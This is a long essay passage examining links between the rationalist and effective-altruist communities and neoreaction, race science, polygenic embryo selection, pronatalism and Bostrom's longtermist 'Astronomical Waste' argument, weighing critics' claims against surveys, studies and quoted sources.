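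Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, replied in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He acknowledged inviting "a handful of controversial speakers" and said he had personally chosen about 40 of the 60 special guests. If all eight guests in the attendee's count had been at Manifest, they would have made up about 13% of its special guests.

Chen had already defended inviting Hanania, who had a connection with the subject because his think tank had helped run a forecasting tournament on Manifold in 2022. When a speaker withdrew from the 2023 festival because of Hanania, Chen (2023) wrote that the two would come to respect each other if they met, and added, "Imagine if the only speakers in attendance were those who agreed with Hanania!" Chen therefore knew about Hanania's past and invited him anyway. He tolerated Hanania's views, but nothing in his replies shows that he shared them.

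A member of the Lighthaven team said the team had rented the building to a paying customer and let the customer choose the speakers. Lightcone's responsibility is smaller than Manifold's, though it grows each time Lightcone rents to the same customer knowing what happened before. The evidence about most of the hundreds of ticket buyers shows only that they attended.

The organisers have kept the festival at Lighthaven. Manifest (2025) advertised the statistician Nate Silver, the blogger Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson among its guests. The announcement for Manifest in June 2026 promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines". Those phrases could be a response to the complaints, but they don't rule out any particular speaker.

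### Yarvin's case against democracy

The pseudonymous attendee also reported that many of the controversial guests went to a party that Curtis Yarvin, the programmer who began neoreaction, held at his home. The party was not part of Manifest. Bentham's Bulldog went too and heard few people say right-wing things, although another guest suspected that people had been careful around a well-known blogger.

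Yarvin began writing as "Mencius Moldbug" in 2007. He argued that universities, newspapers and civil servants, rather than voters, govern a democracy because they decide which opinions are respectable. He called them "the Cathedral" and said they need no secret plan, since each gets ahead by repeating what the others already think.

His alternative is to run the state like a company. Shareholders would own it and appoint a chief executive with complete power. Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026) describes this executive as "unelected" and "unaccountable". The shareholders would want their territory to be valuable, so in theory they would keep it safe and pleasant. Residents could not vote, but they could move to one of many competing states.

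The argument fails if people cannot leave, or if an owner can make more money by mistreating them. King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal possession, with absolute power over it, from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and killed people to force villages to collect rubber, which made him a fortune.

Race is not essential to this theory of government, but it was part of the movement from early on. Yarvin wrote in 2007 that he was not a white nationalist but read white nationalist blogs and was willing to link to them. Many of his followers regarded race science as a truth that the Cathedral suppressed.

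### Neoreaction among the early rationalists

As Moldbug, Yarvin commented on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew. In 2010 he publicly debated Hanson about "futarchy", Hanson's proposal that citizens should vote on goals and prediction markets should choose the policies most likely to achieve them. The debate shows that they took each other's ideas seriously. Both wanted to take decisions away from elected politicians, but Hanson would still let citizens vote on goals, while Yarvin would abolish voting.

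Michael Anissimov, a former media director of the institute Yudkowsky founded, became a neoreactionary and helped to start a blog called *More Right*, a play on LessWrong's name. When a technology website connected the two sites in 2013, Yudkowsky replied that *More Right* had no affiliation with LessWrong, which he described as explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. LessWrong itself only tolerated discussion of neoreaction. Yarvin's comments on a public blog show only that he was present there.

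Critics connected neoreaction with fears about AI well before Gebru and Torres proposed the TESCREAL acronym. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017) presented neoreaction as a strange outgrowth of the Californian ideology and called its other name, the "Dark Enlightenment", a distorted echo of Yudkowsky's vision.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal and his email

The psychiatrist Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander, is probably the most widely read rationalist blogger. In March 2013 he set out the neoreactionaries' case as persuasively as he could. That October he answered it in "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", which is about 30,000 words long and tests their claims against historical evidence. For example, they claimed that kings secure on their thrones governed more peacefully than politicians, and he responded by citing the rebellions and wars of succession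 that kings had faced.

Four months later Alexander sent a private email to an acquaintance, Topher Brennan (not the Brennan who criticised the TESCREAL label). Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity" was probably partly correct, or at least very hard to disprove, and that neoreactionaries produced a great deal of garbage with occasional pieces of gold. He asked Brennan not to tell anyone. Brennan published the email in February 2021, days after the New York Times ran an article on Alexander's blog.

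Alexander opposed neoreactionary politics publicly and in detail, but in 2014 he privately endorsed some of race science. His readers can reasonably say that he was looking for true claims in an unpromising place and that an email from 2014 may not represent what he thinks now. But his request for secrecy gives critics a good argument. If an influential writer hid such a view because he feared the reaction, others may have done so too, though the email can't show how many, and the view could be more common than the public record suggests.

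### The "AI cult" and the Dark Enlightenment

By 2025 Yarvin had a far larger audience. Barba-Kay (2025), in *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*, describes Yarvin's debate that May with the political theorist Danielle Allen at the Harvard Faculty Club. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, says that Yarvin has influenced powerful figures in the Trump administration, and that he is original in combining anti-democratic theory with a "computational understanding of society". In a companion essay, *A theorist of American authoritarianism* (2026), Rosenberg asks whether Yarvin's eccentric mixture of ideas reflects chaos more than the order he wants.

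Other writers treat his movement as part of the ideology of AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, divides what she calls "technofascism" into the Dark Enlightenment and an "AI cult" that she links to the TESCREAL bundle. She argues that the cult's billionaires want to automate human labour and replace democracy with rule by a few rich men. Front Porch Republic's *A Much-Needed Reaction to The Dark Enlightenment* (2026) calls the Dark Enlightenment perhaps the most harmful of the emerging ideologies and the most relevant to AI's effect on society.

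Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk, and she has good reason to worry about how he uses his money and influence. But his example does not show that Yarvin's ideas and longtermism depend on each other. The state Yarvin proposes could exist without advanced AI, and longtermism contains no argument for monarchy.

Yarvin resembles the young Yudkowsky in one respect. He would trust a chief executive with unlimited power, much as Yudkowsky would have trusted a superintelligence. AI safety researchers now worry about what a powerful agent would do if nobody could stop it, which is close to the usual objection to Yarvin.

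### What surveys show

The best direct evidence of how many rationalists accept neoreaction comes from LessWrong's surveys. In 2014, 29 of 1,503 respondents (1.9%) called themselves neoreactionaries, and in 2016, 28 of 3,060 (0.9%) did. Asked in 2014 to choose from five broad political positions, about two-thirds of respondents chose liberal or social democratic, a quarter chose libertarian and fewer than one in twenty chose conservative.

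Effective altruists also lean left. *Against TESCREALISM* puts 72% of them on the left or centre-left, which matches the 2019 EA Survey, which had 2,513 respondents. Although the respondents were volunteers, these results make it very unlikely that neoreaction is common in either community.

The surveys are less informative about race. Alexander was not a neoreactionary, but he gave some credence to the claim that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, and a question about political identity would not have revealed that. To test whether "pervasive" is accurate, a survey would have to ask directly about race and intelligence, promise anonymity, and put the same questions to a comparison group, such as programmers with no connection to these movements.

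Both communities are mostly white and male. In the 2019 EA Survey, 87% of respondents were white and 71% were men. In LessWrong's 2014 survey, roughly 85% were white and roughly 85% were men. Racism and sexism could contribute to these figures, but so could recruitment from elite universities, computing and philosophy, where men were already the majority. Researchers would need to know who stopped coming after a first meeting, and why, to tell these explanations apart.

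### Open discussion and the people who leave

Defenders of Manifest say that people correct bad ideas by arguing about them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that anyone who reasons carefully about ethics will reach some conclusion that others find repugnant. Peter Singer, for instance, has defended infanticide in some cases, and philosophers would lose a great deal if they refused to hear him. A conference might also moderate people with extreme views by bringing them into contact with others.

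Hjalmar Wijk replied that accepting an unwelcome implication of a theory is different from repeatedly choosing to write racist things despite criticism, because others can infer from the writing what a person values and how they are likely to treat people. This distinction defeats the comparison with Singer, but it doesn't settle what to do about someone who has disowned his earlier writing, as Hanania has. Another commenter objected, however, that Hanania was still campaigning to repeal the best-known American law against racial discrimination.

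The critics mostly worry about the people who stay away. A Black philosophy student told Cherwell that it terrified her that someone who might have taught her would suggest her race made her less intelligent. Banu wrote that she found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard and would take little part in the comments on her own post. In *Do better please* (2023), a long-standing utilitarian said he could no longer recommend effective altruism, because newcomers might read the forum and wonder whether he was racist.

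A debate open to every opinion can therefore lose some of the people best placed to challenge one of them. Chen hoped that critics would come and argue with Hanania, but this would be more demanding for a Black guest than for a white one, who would not have to defend their own intelligence. Organisers can also easily miss this loss. Manifest's attendees rated the 2024 festival 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend, but the form did not go to people who had stayed away because of the guest list.

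## Embryo selection and pronatalism

Two guests the Guardian named in its article on Manifest have worked in embryo screening. Steve Hsu co-founded the company Genomic Prediction, and Jonathan Anomaly works for its competitor Herasight. Such companies use an embryo's DNA to estimate the future child's risk of common diseases, and some also predict intelligence. Their service is the closest thing on sale to what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics.

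### From IVF to a polygenic score

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces more embryos than a couple will use. A few days after fertilisation, an embryologist takes some cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads its DNA at the places where people commonly differ. Clinics have used related tests for more than twenty years to find embryos with an extra chromosome or a single-gene disease.

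Diabetes, height and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. To predict such a trait, researchers compare the DNA of several hundred thousand people with their medical records or test results, and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the trait. An embryo's "polygenic score" is the sum of these estimates for the variants it carries. Parents compare the scores to choose which embryo to implant. Nobody edits any DNA, so parents can choose only among chance combinations of their own genes.

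A genetic variant can receive a high estimated effect without doing anything in the body. People who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out, and a score reflects some of those circumstances as well as biology. This helps the score predict differences between strangers but not between a couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home, so companies need to test their scores on siblings.

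### How many IQ points selection could add

The average gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one is roughly:

gain = r × (15 ÷ √2) × m

- r is the predictor's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the score and IQ. Its square is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains.
- 15 ÷ √2, or 10.6, accounts for the spread among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and the genetic scores of siblings have only half the variance of strangers' scores.
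- m is the highest value to expect from n random draws on a standard bell curve. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known with an estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a nearly perfect predictor and a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten would then gain 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table, calls this the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The returns diminish quickly, and even the best of a thousand embryos would gain only about 24 points.

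No such predictor existed. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a real polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They randomly paired the men's genomes to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated their embryos. Selecting the embryo with the highest score gained an average of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos, the typical number from an IVF cycle, and about 3 with ten.

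The two papers don't contradict each other. The formula gives roughly the right answer for both, and for the newest commercial score, once the accuracy changes:

| Predictor | Variation explained | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

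Nucleus announced its score in September 2026, claiming it could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Without screening, parents would get an average embryo, not the lowest, so the company's own whitepaper puts the benefit at about 7 points with ten embryos, or 5 with five.

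Nucleus appropriately tested the score on siblings, using about 40,000 people of European ancestry. But the participants took only a short reasoning quiz, and the company adjusted the result upwards to estimate what an error-free test would have shown. If it overestimated the quiz's errors, the predicted gain is too high. The critical analysis *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that even the best possible predictor of this type would add only about 6 points when choosing among ten embryos. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the maximum at 9.

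Herasight makes similar claims. Scott Alexander's survey of the market, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, credits Herasight's predictor with 6 to 9 IQ points. According to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, the predictor explains 16% of the variation in cognitive ability and works almost as well between siblings. Aporia, a magazine that often publishes claims about race and IQ, is a sympathetic source, but it too reports that the score loses about a third of its strength among Black Americans.

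The average gain from selection is a poor guide to what any one family would get. Karavani and colleagues calculated the result for average parents choosing among ten embryos, using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. On generous assumptions about what else the parents know, the chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125. About one such child in four would still be below the population average. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the same researchers, adds that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the large families with grown children that they examined.

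IVF reduces the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In Gwern's model, which used 2016 predictors, such losses reduced a theoretical gain of about 3 IQ points to less than 1. Selecting for intelligence may also select for anorexia and autism, which Carmi Lab notes are associated with the same variants as higher IQ.

### The companies and their regulators

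The first child chosen with the help of polygenic scores was born in 2020. By 2026 several companies offered the service to American parents. Orchid estimates only health risks, while Herasight adds height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus also offers eye and hair colour (Michigan Public, 2026). Genomic Prediction charges $1,000 per embryo and Orchid $2,500, on top of $15,000 to $20,000 for each cycle of IVF (Martschenko and Trejo, *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*). One Nucleus customer told CBS News that she had paid about $10,000. She said she wanted a healthy baby and wasn't using the test to determine what the child might look like.

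Herasight's standard service costs $50,000, and its cheaper version leaves out IQ. In *The practical guide to superbabies*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant called that omission a "red flag" because people who could afford only the cheaper version would miss something important. The comment shows that some rationalists see predicting intelligence as a benefit that everyone should eventually have.

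Several of the investors appear in Gebru and Torres's account of AI. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has backed Nucleus, which had raised about $32 million by January 2025, and Sam Altman was an early investor in Genomic Prediction. Altman has also backed Preventive, which hopes to edit embryos' genes. These investments show that the same rich people find both AI and embryo technologies attractive, but not that either man funds AI to improve human heredity.

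No US federal law forbids parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ. The strongest official rebuke so far came in September 2026, when the advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. British law allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions, but some patients have obtained their embryos' raw data and sent it to American companies.

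Doctors' organisations oppose the practice. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, even for disease, outside supervised research. The society's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out screening for non-medical traits altogether. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had already warned in a 2024 statement that laboratories had no agreed standards for scoring embryos.

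### Permission, duty and Habermas's objection

*Liberal Eugenics* (2004), by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is the best-known defence of leaving such choices to parents. Parents already try to raise their children's abilities through diet, schooling and music lessons, and Agar argued that if an improvement is acceptable through upbringing, it is also acceptable through genes. He thought the state should not decide which traits are best, but may stop parents from making choices that would limit the kinds of life their child could lead. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against the radical enhancement that transhumanists hope for, so a person can support liberal eugenics without wanting to create posthumans.

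Julian Savulescu argued that parents are not just permitted to select embryos but have a duty to. His principle of procreative beneficence, published in 2001, holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they can expect to go best. Suppose a woman with rubella learns that a child conceived now will probably be disabled, but one conceived in three months will not. Most people think she should wait, even though she would then have a different child. Savulescu thinks choosing between embryos is similar. He applied the principle to intelligence even if this increased inequality, though he would allow only persuading parents, not compelling them.

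The comparison is much weaker for intelligence. Rubella can cause deafness and heart defects, but it is far from obvious that a person with an IQ of 107 has a better life than one with an IQ of 100. Some advantages of a high IQ also come at other people's expense. Live Science quotes Hsu's pitch that parents would be interested in a child with three times the chance of getting into MIT. MIT has a limited number of places, so if every applicant's parents had bought the same advantage, it would cancel out. A couple who can conceive without help would also have to weigh an expected gain of a few IQ points against the cost, discomfort and medical risks of IVF.

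Jürgen Habermas objected on the child's behalf in *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001. Children can argue with the way their parents raised them and reject it as adults, but they can't do this with a genetic plan. Habermas feared that people who knew their parents had designed them would find it harder to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as their parents' equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

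His objection fits gene editing better than embryo selection. Parents who select an embryo don't alter anyone's genes, and the resulting child would not have existed with different ones. They also determine very little at present, because the predictions are so uncertain. But they may be much more confident in those predictions than the science warrants. If they paid $50,000 for the cleverest embryo and their son is among the quarter who turn out below average, he may well feel that he has failed to be the child they paid for.

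### Whether it is eugenics when nobody is forced

Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told Fortune that his company's work for couples "has nothing to do with eugenics". Fabo (2026) takes the opposite view in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*. Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence is eugenics in Galton's sense, which did not require force. But most people now associate the word with forced sterilisation, and an embryo test involves nothing comparable.

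Agar has argued that supporters should accept the word "eugenics" because it reminds people of the history and of what could go wrong again. This is more candid than Sadeghi's denial. But critics who use the word still have to say what is wrong with voluntary eugenics, because the label alone doesn't show that a couple has harmed anyone.

Martschenko and Trejo warn that unequal access to screening could create systematic differences in DNA between racial and economic groups. They write that the present differences between these groups do not come from such genetic differences. For now, only people who can afford IVF can use the scores, which work best for those of European ancestry. If the scores improve and prices stay high, wealthy families could pass on a small genetic advantage as well as money and schooling, and others might then cite that advantage as proof that the rich deserve their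 position. The argument depends on predictors that don't yet exist. It also partly supports making the tests cheaper, as the participant on LessWrong wanted. People who object to ranking embryos at all, as many disability advocates do, would not accept that remedy.

### Pronatalism and its strands

Pronatalists regard low birth rates as a serious problem and want people to have more children. American women now have about 1.6 children on average, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. Elon Musk, who has at least fourteen children, has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Shivon Zilis, the mother of several of his children, says that "he really wants smart people to have kids".

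That remark concerns who has children as well as how many are born, and it is close to Galton's positive eugenics. Pronatalists need not care who has children. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that a shrinking world would have fewer people to invent and discover things, and that societies should make parenthood easier for everyone. They reject coercion and don't rank parents by intelligence. Yet Musk's foundation gave $10 million to the University of Texas research group that Spears leads, so pronatalists with different motives can support the same work.

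Malcolm and Simone Collins, a couple from Pennsylvania, are the best-known pronatalists in the technology world. They have used polygenic scores to choose among their embryos. They say they want many different cultures to survive the decline in births, each by its own methods, and they oppose government control over who has children.

The Collinses have spoken at the Natal conferences, which Kevin Dolan organised in Austin in 2023 and 2025. The audience also included religious traditionalists and far-right activists, some of whom worry mainly about the birth rate of white people. These groups all want more births but disagree about how children should be conceived. Many religious conservatives object to IVF because clinics discard embryos. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation,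 argues that embryo screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love for children, a position close to that of the left-wing philosopher Habermas.

Some longtermists worry about low birth rates because of their effect on technological progress. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill warned that progress could stall as the number of researchers falls. He mentioned cloning scientists of Einstein's ability, or engineering people to be better at research, as ways to compensate. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two existential-risk institutes, gave nearly half a million dollars to the Collinses' pronatalist foundation in 2022. The donation is a direct financial link between AI safety and pronatalism, but the Collinses are not AI safety campaigners, and Malcolm Collins has argued publicly against Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably kill everyone.

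### Enhanced people and the alignment problem

Embryo selection has a closer connection with AI safety than pronatalism does. Shulman worked on his paper with Bostrom while he was a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced it to the institute's readers. Shulman had also described a more powerful method in 2009. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* presents it as a possible path to superintelligence. It has four steps:

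1. Scientists select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs.
3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process, fitting many generations of selection into a few years.

Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add 65 IQ points, though probably fewer because each round leaves less variation to select from. Without a way to make usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody has yet, they expected the effects of embryo selection over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

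Bostrom connected embryo selection with AI in *Superintelligence*. He thought more intelligent people would probably build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. But he also thought enhancement might help safety research more than it helped AI research. Engineers can improve a machine by trial and error, but controlling a superintelligence may require more foresight because people may have only one chance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call on governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They suggest that humans could meanwhile make themselves intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for people.

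Others who worry about AI have doubted this from the start. In *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that much cleverer people might reduce existential risk, but was "pretty sure" that nobody should divert the field's scarce resources to producing them. Another replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. A third rewrote I. J. Good's argument about the intelligence explosion with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine, and kept the condition that this person be docile. An enhanced human would be less alien than a machine and would take twenty years to grow up, but intelligence alone would not make that person trustworthy.

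The delay is the biggest practical difficulty. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Someone who expects AGI within ten years therefore has little reason to support embryo selection as a safety measure. It makes sense only with something like Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, in which governments first stop AI development for decades.

Today's scores would also be too weak. Of 10,000 children of average parents, about 14 would normally have an IQ above 145. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos using a score as good as Nucleus claims its own is, the number would rise to about 50. Several thousand such children are already born in the United States every year. The plan needs iterated selection, gene editing or some way to enhance adults, and most AI safety research proceeds without any of them.

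Habermas's objection also applies more strongly to this plan than to anything the companies sell. A couple who choose an embryo with a low risk of diabetes can assume the child will be glad of it, but someone who creates a child hoping the child will solve the alignment problem has chosen that child's work before birth.

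## "Astronomical Waste" and the settlement of space

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how many people could be born if humanity spread through space, and how many potential lives it loses by waiting. He wrote that stars are already heating "empty rooms" with energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The paper is an early statement of the reasoning behind longtermism.

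### Lives lost by waiting

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He estimated that computers powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds. He also made a more cautious estimate for biological people, assuming 10 billion could live around an average star.

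| | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| People in the supercluster | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10<sup>29</sup> | Over 10<sup>13</sup> |

The last row assumes that a life lasts about a century, which is roughly 3 billion seconds.

These figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that humanity has a chance p of settling space, and that the settlement would last T years. Suppose also that people could raise p by one percentage point by starting D years later, which shortens the settlement by D years. They break even when:

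(p + 0.01)(T − D) = pT, so D = 0.01T ÷ (p + 0.01)

If T is a billion years and p is 0.99, D is 10 million years. If p is 0.5, D is nearly 20 million. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom could say that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk was worth a delay of "over 10 million years". According to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, later authors typically use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never expanding, rather than by expanding late.

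### What the result depends on

The number of people per star cancels out of this calculation, so the preference for safety over speed does not depend on digital minds. Counting digital minds fully multiplies the stakes by 10<sup>15</sup>. Even without them, the supercluster could hold more than ten trillion times as many people as are alive today.

The result depends much more on the total view in population ethics. On this view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, so creating a happy person is a gain, just as making an existing person happier is. Someone who rejects the total view can say that people who are never born lose nothing.

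The total view predates the Extropians. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres also credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with probably the first estimate of how many future lives extinction would prevent. In 1983 Sagan estimated 500 trillion, assuming that a steady population would stay on Earth for another ten million years.

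Bostrom's figure also depends on humanity being fairly safe for a very long time once it has survived the present dangers. If humanity instead faced a 20% risk of extinction in this and every future century, it would survive four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk to 19% would raise that average to 4.05 centuries, a gain of five years rather than 10 million. Many longtermists expect the risk to fall almost to zero, either because settlements on many worlds would be unlikely to perish together or because a friendly superintelligence would deal with the other dangers. A critic who finds both possibilities far-fetched can reject Bostrom's result without disputing his ethics.

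### Whether it licenses sacrificing living people

In *Against longtermism* (Aeon, 2021), Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". They made a similar case in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), using the example of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had calculated that if 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the two are equally valuable, since 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> is a million. Torres inferred that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose between them. With a larger future population, the same calculation could justify letting billions die. In the New Statesman, Torres asked what would be "off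 the table" for someone who believed that the end was a paradise of infinite value.

Torres also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Torres connects this with white supremacy. Beckstead was comparing the side effects of saving lives, other things being equal, and as a graduate student he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. But the passage shows how an ethics based on counting everyone equally can lead to ranking lives by their usefulness.

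Torres sometimes quotes Bostrom without important context. They cite his advice that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". In the next section of his paper, Bostrom considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. He says such people should treat existential risk as a "very important but not completely dominating concern" if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settlement of space.

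Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism under several moral theories. Even someone who sees no value in creating extra people can care whether those who will live anyway live well or under a permanent tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill also accept that morality may forbid some acts whatever the benefits, so they limit their claim about what people ought to do to choices where no serious moral constraint applies, such as a philanthropist's choice between charities. This answers the charge that longtermism requires killing, but not the charge that it neglects the poor, because money the philanthropist spends on the far future can't also buy malaria nets.

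Brennan replies that ordinary views about climate change already give weight to people who do not yet exist. For example, making petrol expensive hurts people today, mostly to benefit people born later. This comparison supports concern for people who will exist, but does not show that it would be a tragedy if they never existed. Bostrom's figures depend on that claim, which Torres denies.

Brennan is more persuasive about what longtermists do in practice. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy support both present and future people, partly because the best opportunities in any one cause run out. Longtermism could even make climate change a higher priority. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and Brennan thinks a longtermist should take that seriously enough to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for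 one because they think other threats are greater. Ord, for example, puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Brennan concludes that their real disagreement with Torres is about facts.

### Tiny probabilities

Weighing tiny chances of enormous benefits leads to a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". In it, an unarmed stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises to use magic to save a huge number of lives in return. However little the victim believes him, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Brennan says longtermists generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid them.

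In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, and that he would keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths would have risen by 22%, but the chance that any were left would be about 1 in 840.

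Most longtermists would refuse to go on, but it is hard to say where they should stop. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who rejects such gambles must either sometimes turn down a vastly larger benefit because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Both options seem wrong, so although many longtermists reject fanatical conclusions, they have no agreed theory that explains why.

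### Counting only people alive today

People who worry about AI can avoid this problem if the risk is not tiny. The table shows how many lives a cut in extinction risk would save on average, first counting only the 8 billion people now alive and then adding Greaves and MacAskill's 10<sup>14</sup> future people.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Present people only | With future people |
|---|---|---|
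| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | 2.5 billion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 1 million |

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save as many lives, in expectation, as ending malaria for more than 130 years. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people, and the same sum spent on AI safety would do as well if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Someone who puts that risk at 1 in 10 would have to believe that a billion dollars can reduce it by 1/4,000 of its size. That bet is not fanatical, but nobody knows how to measure whether the money has this effect. The comparison also slightly overstates the case for AI safety, because many people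 alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe several decades away.

Torres accepts the moral part of this argument. In the 2025 paper, Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which people die, from "Being Extinct", the state afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the loss of all future generations made the death of everyone far worse than the death of 99% of people. Torres disagrees, with some qualifications, and holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. But they write that extinction caused by a superintelligence would be "unimaginably terrible", and they favour measures to prevent such catastrophes, though they are sceptical that AI will cause one.

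Bostrom also noticed in 2003 that delay matters much more if only living people count. About 60 million people die every year. If a safe superintelligence could end disease and ageing, each year of waiting would mean 60 million preventable deaths, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of sixteen months rather than 10 million years. To be justified, a thirty-year moratorium would have to cut the risk by more than 22 percentage points. Eliezer Yudkowsky could support one on these terms, because he puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Someone who puts it at 10% could do so only if they doubted the cures or also counted future people.

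### Colonies on empty worlds

Bostrom treats space as a stock of resources going to waste, much as European colonists once described land. In 1689 John Locke called uncultivated land "waste" and argued that people could make it their property by working it. English colonists used this reasoning to take land that Native Americans hunted on. Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, also links today's space industry to colonialism. In *Astrotopia* (2022), she argues that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos have inherited a Christian story about a people destined to possess a new land, and that such stories have long made conquest look like salvation.

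Colonists killed people and took their homes, whereas space has no known inhabitants to dispossess, which removes the worst part of the comparison. But space projects can still wrong people on Earth. In January 2024 the president of the Navajo Nation objected to a private lander due to carry human ashes to the Moon, which the Navajo hold sacred. Bostrom mentions other civilisations only in a footnote, as rivals who might settle distant regions before humans could, and does not say how settlers should treat a weaker civilisation if they met one.

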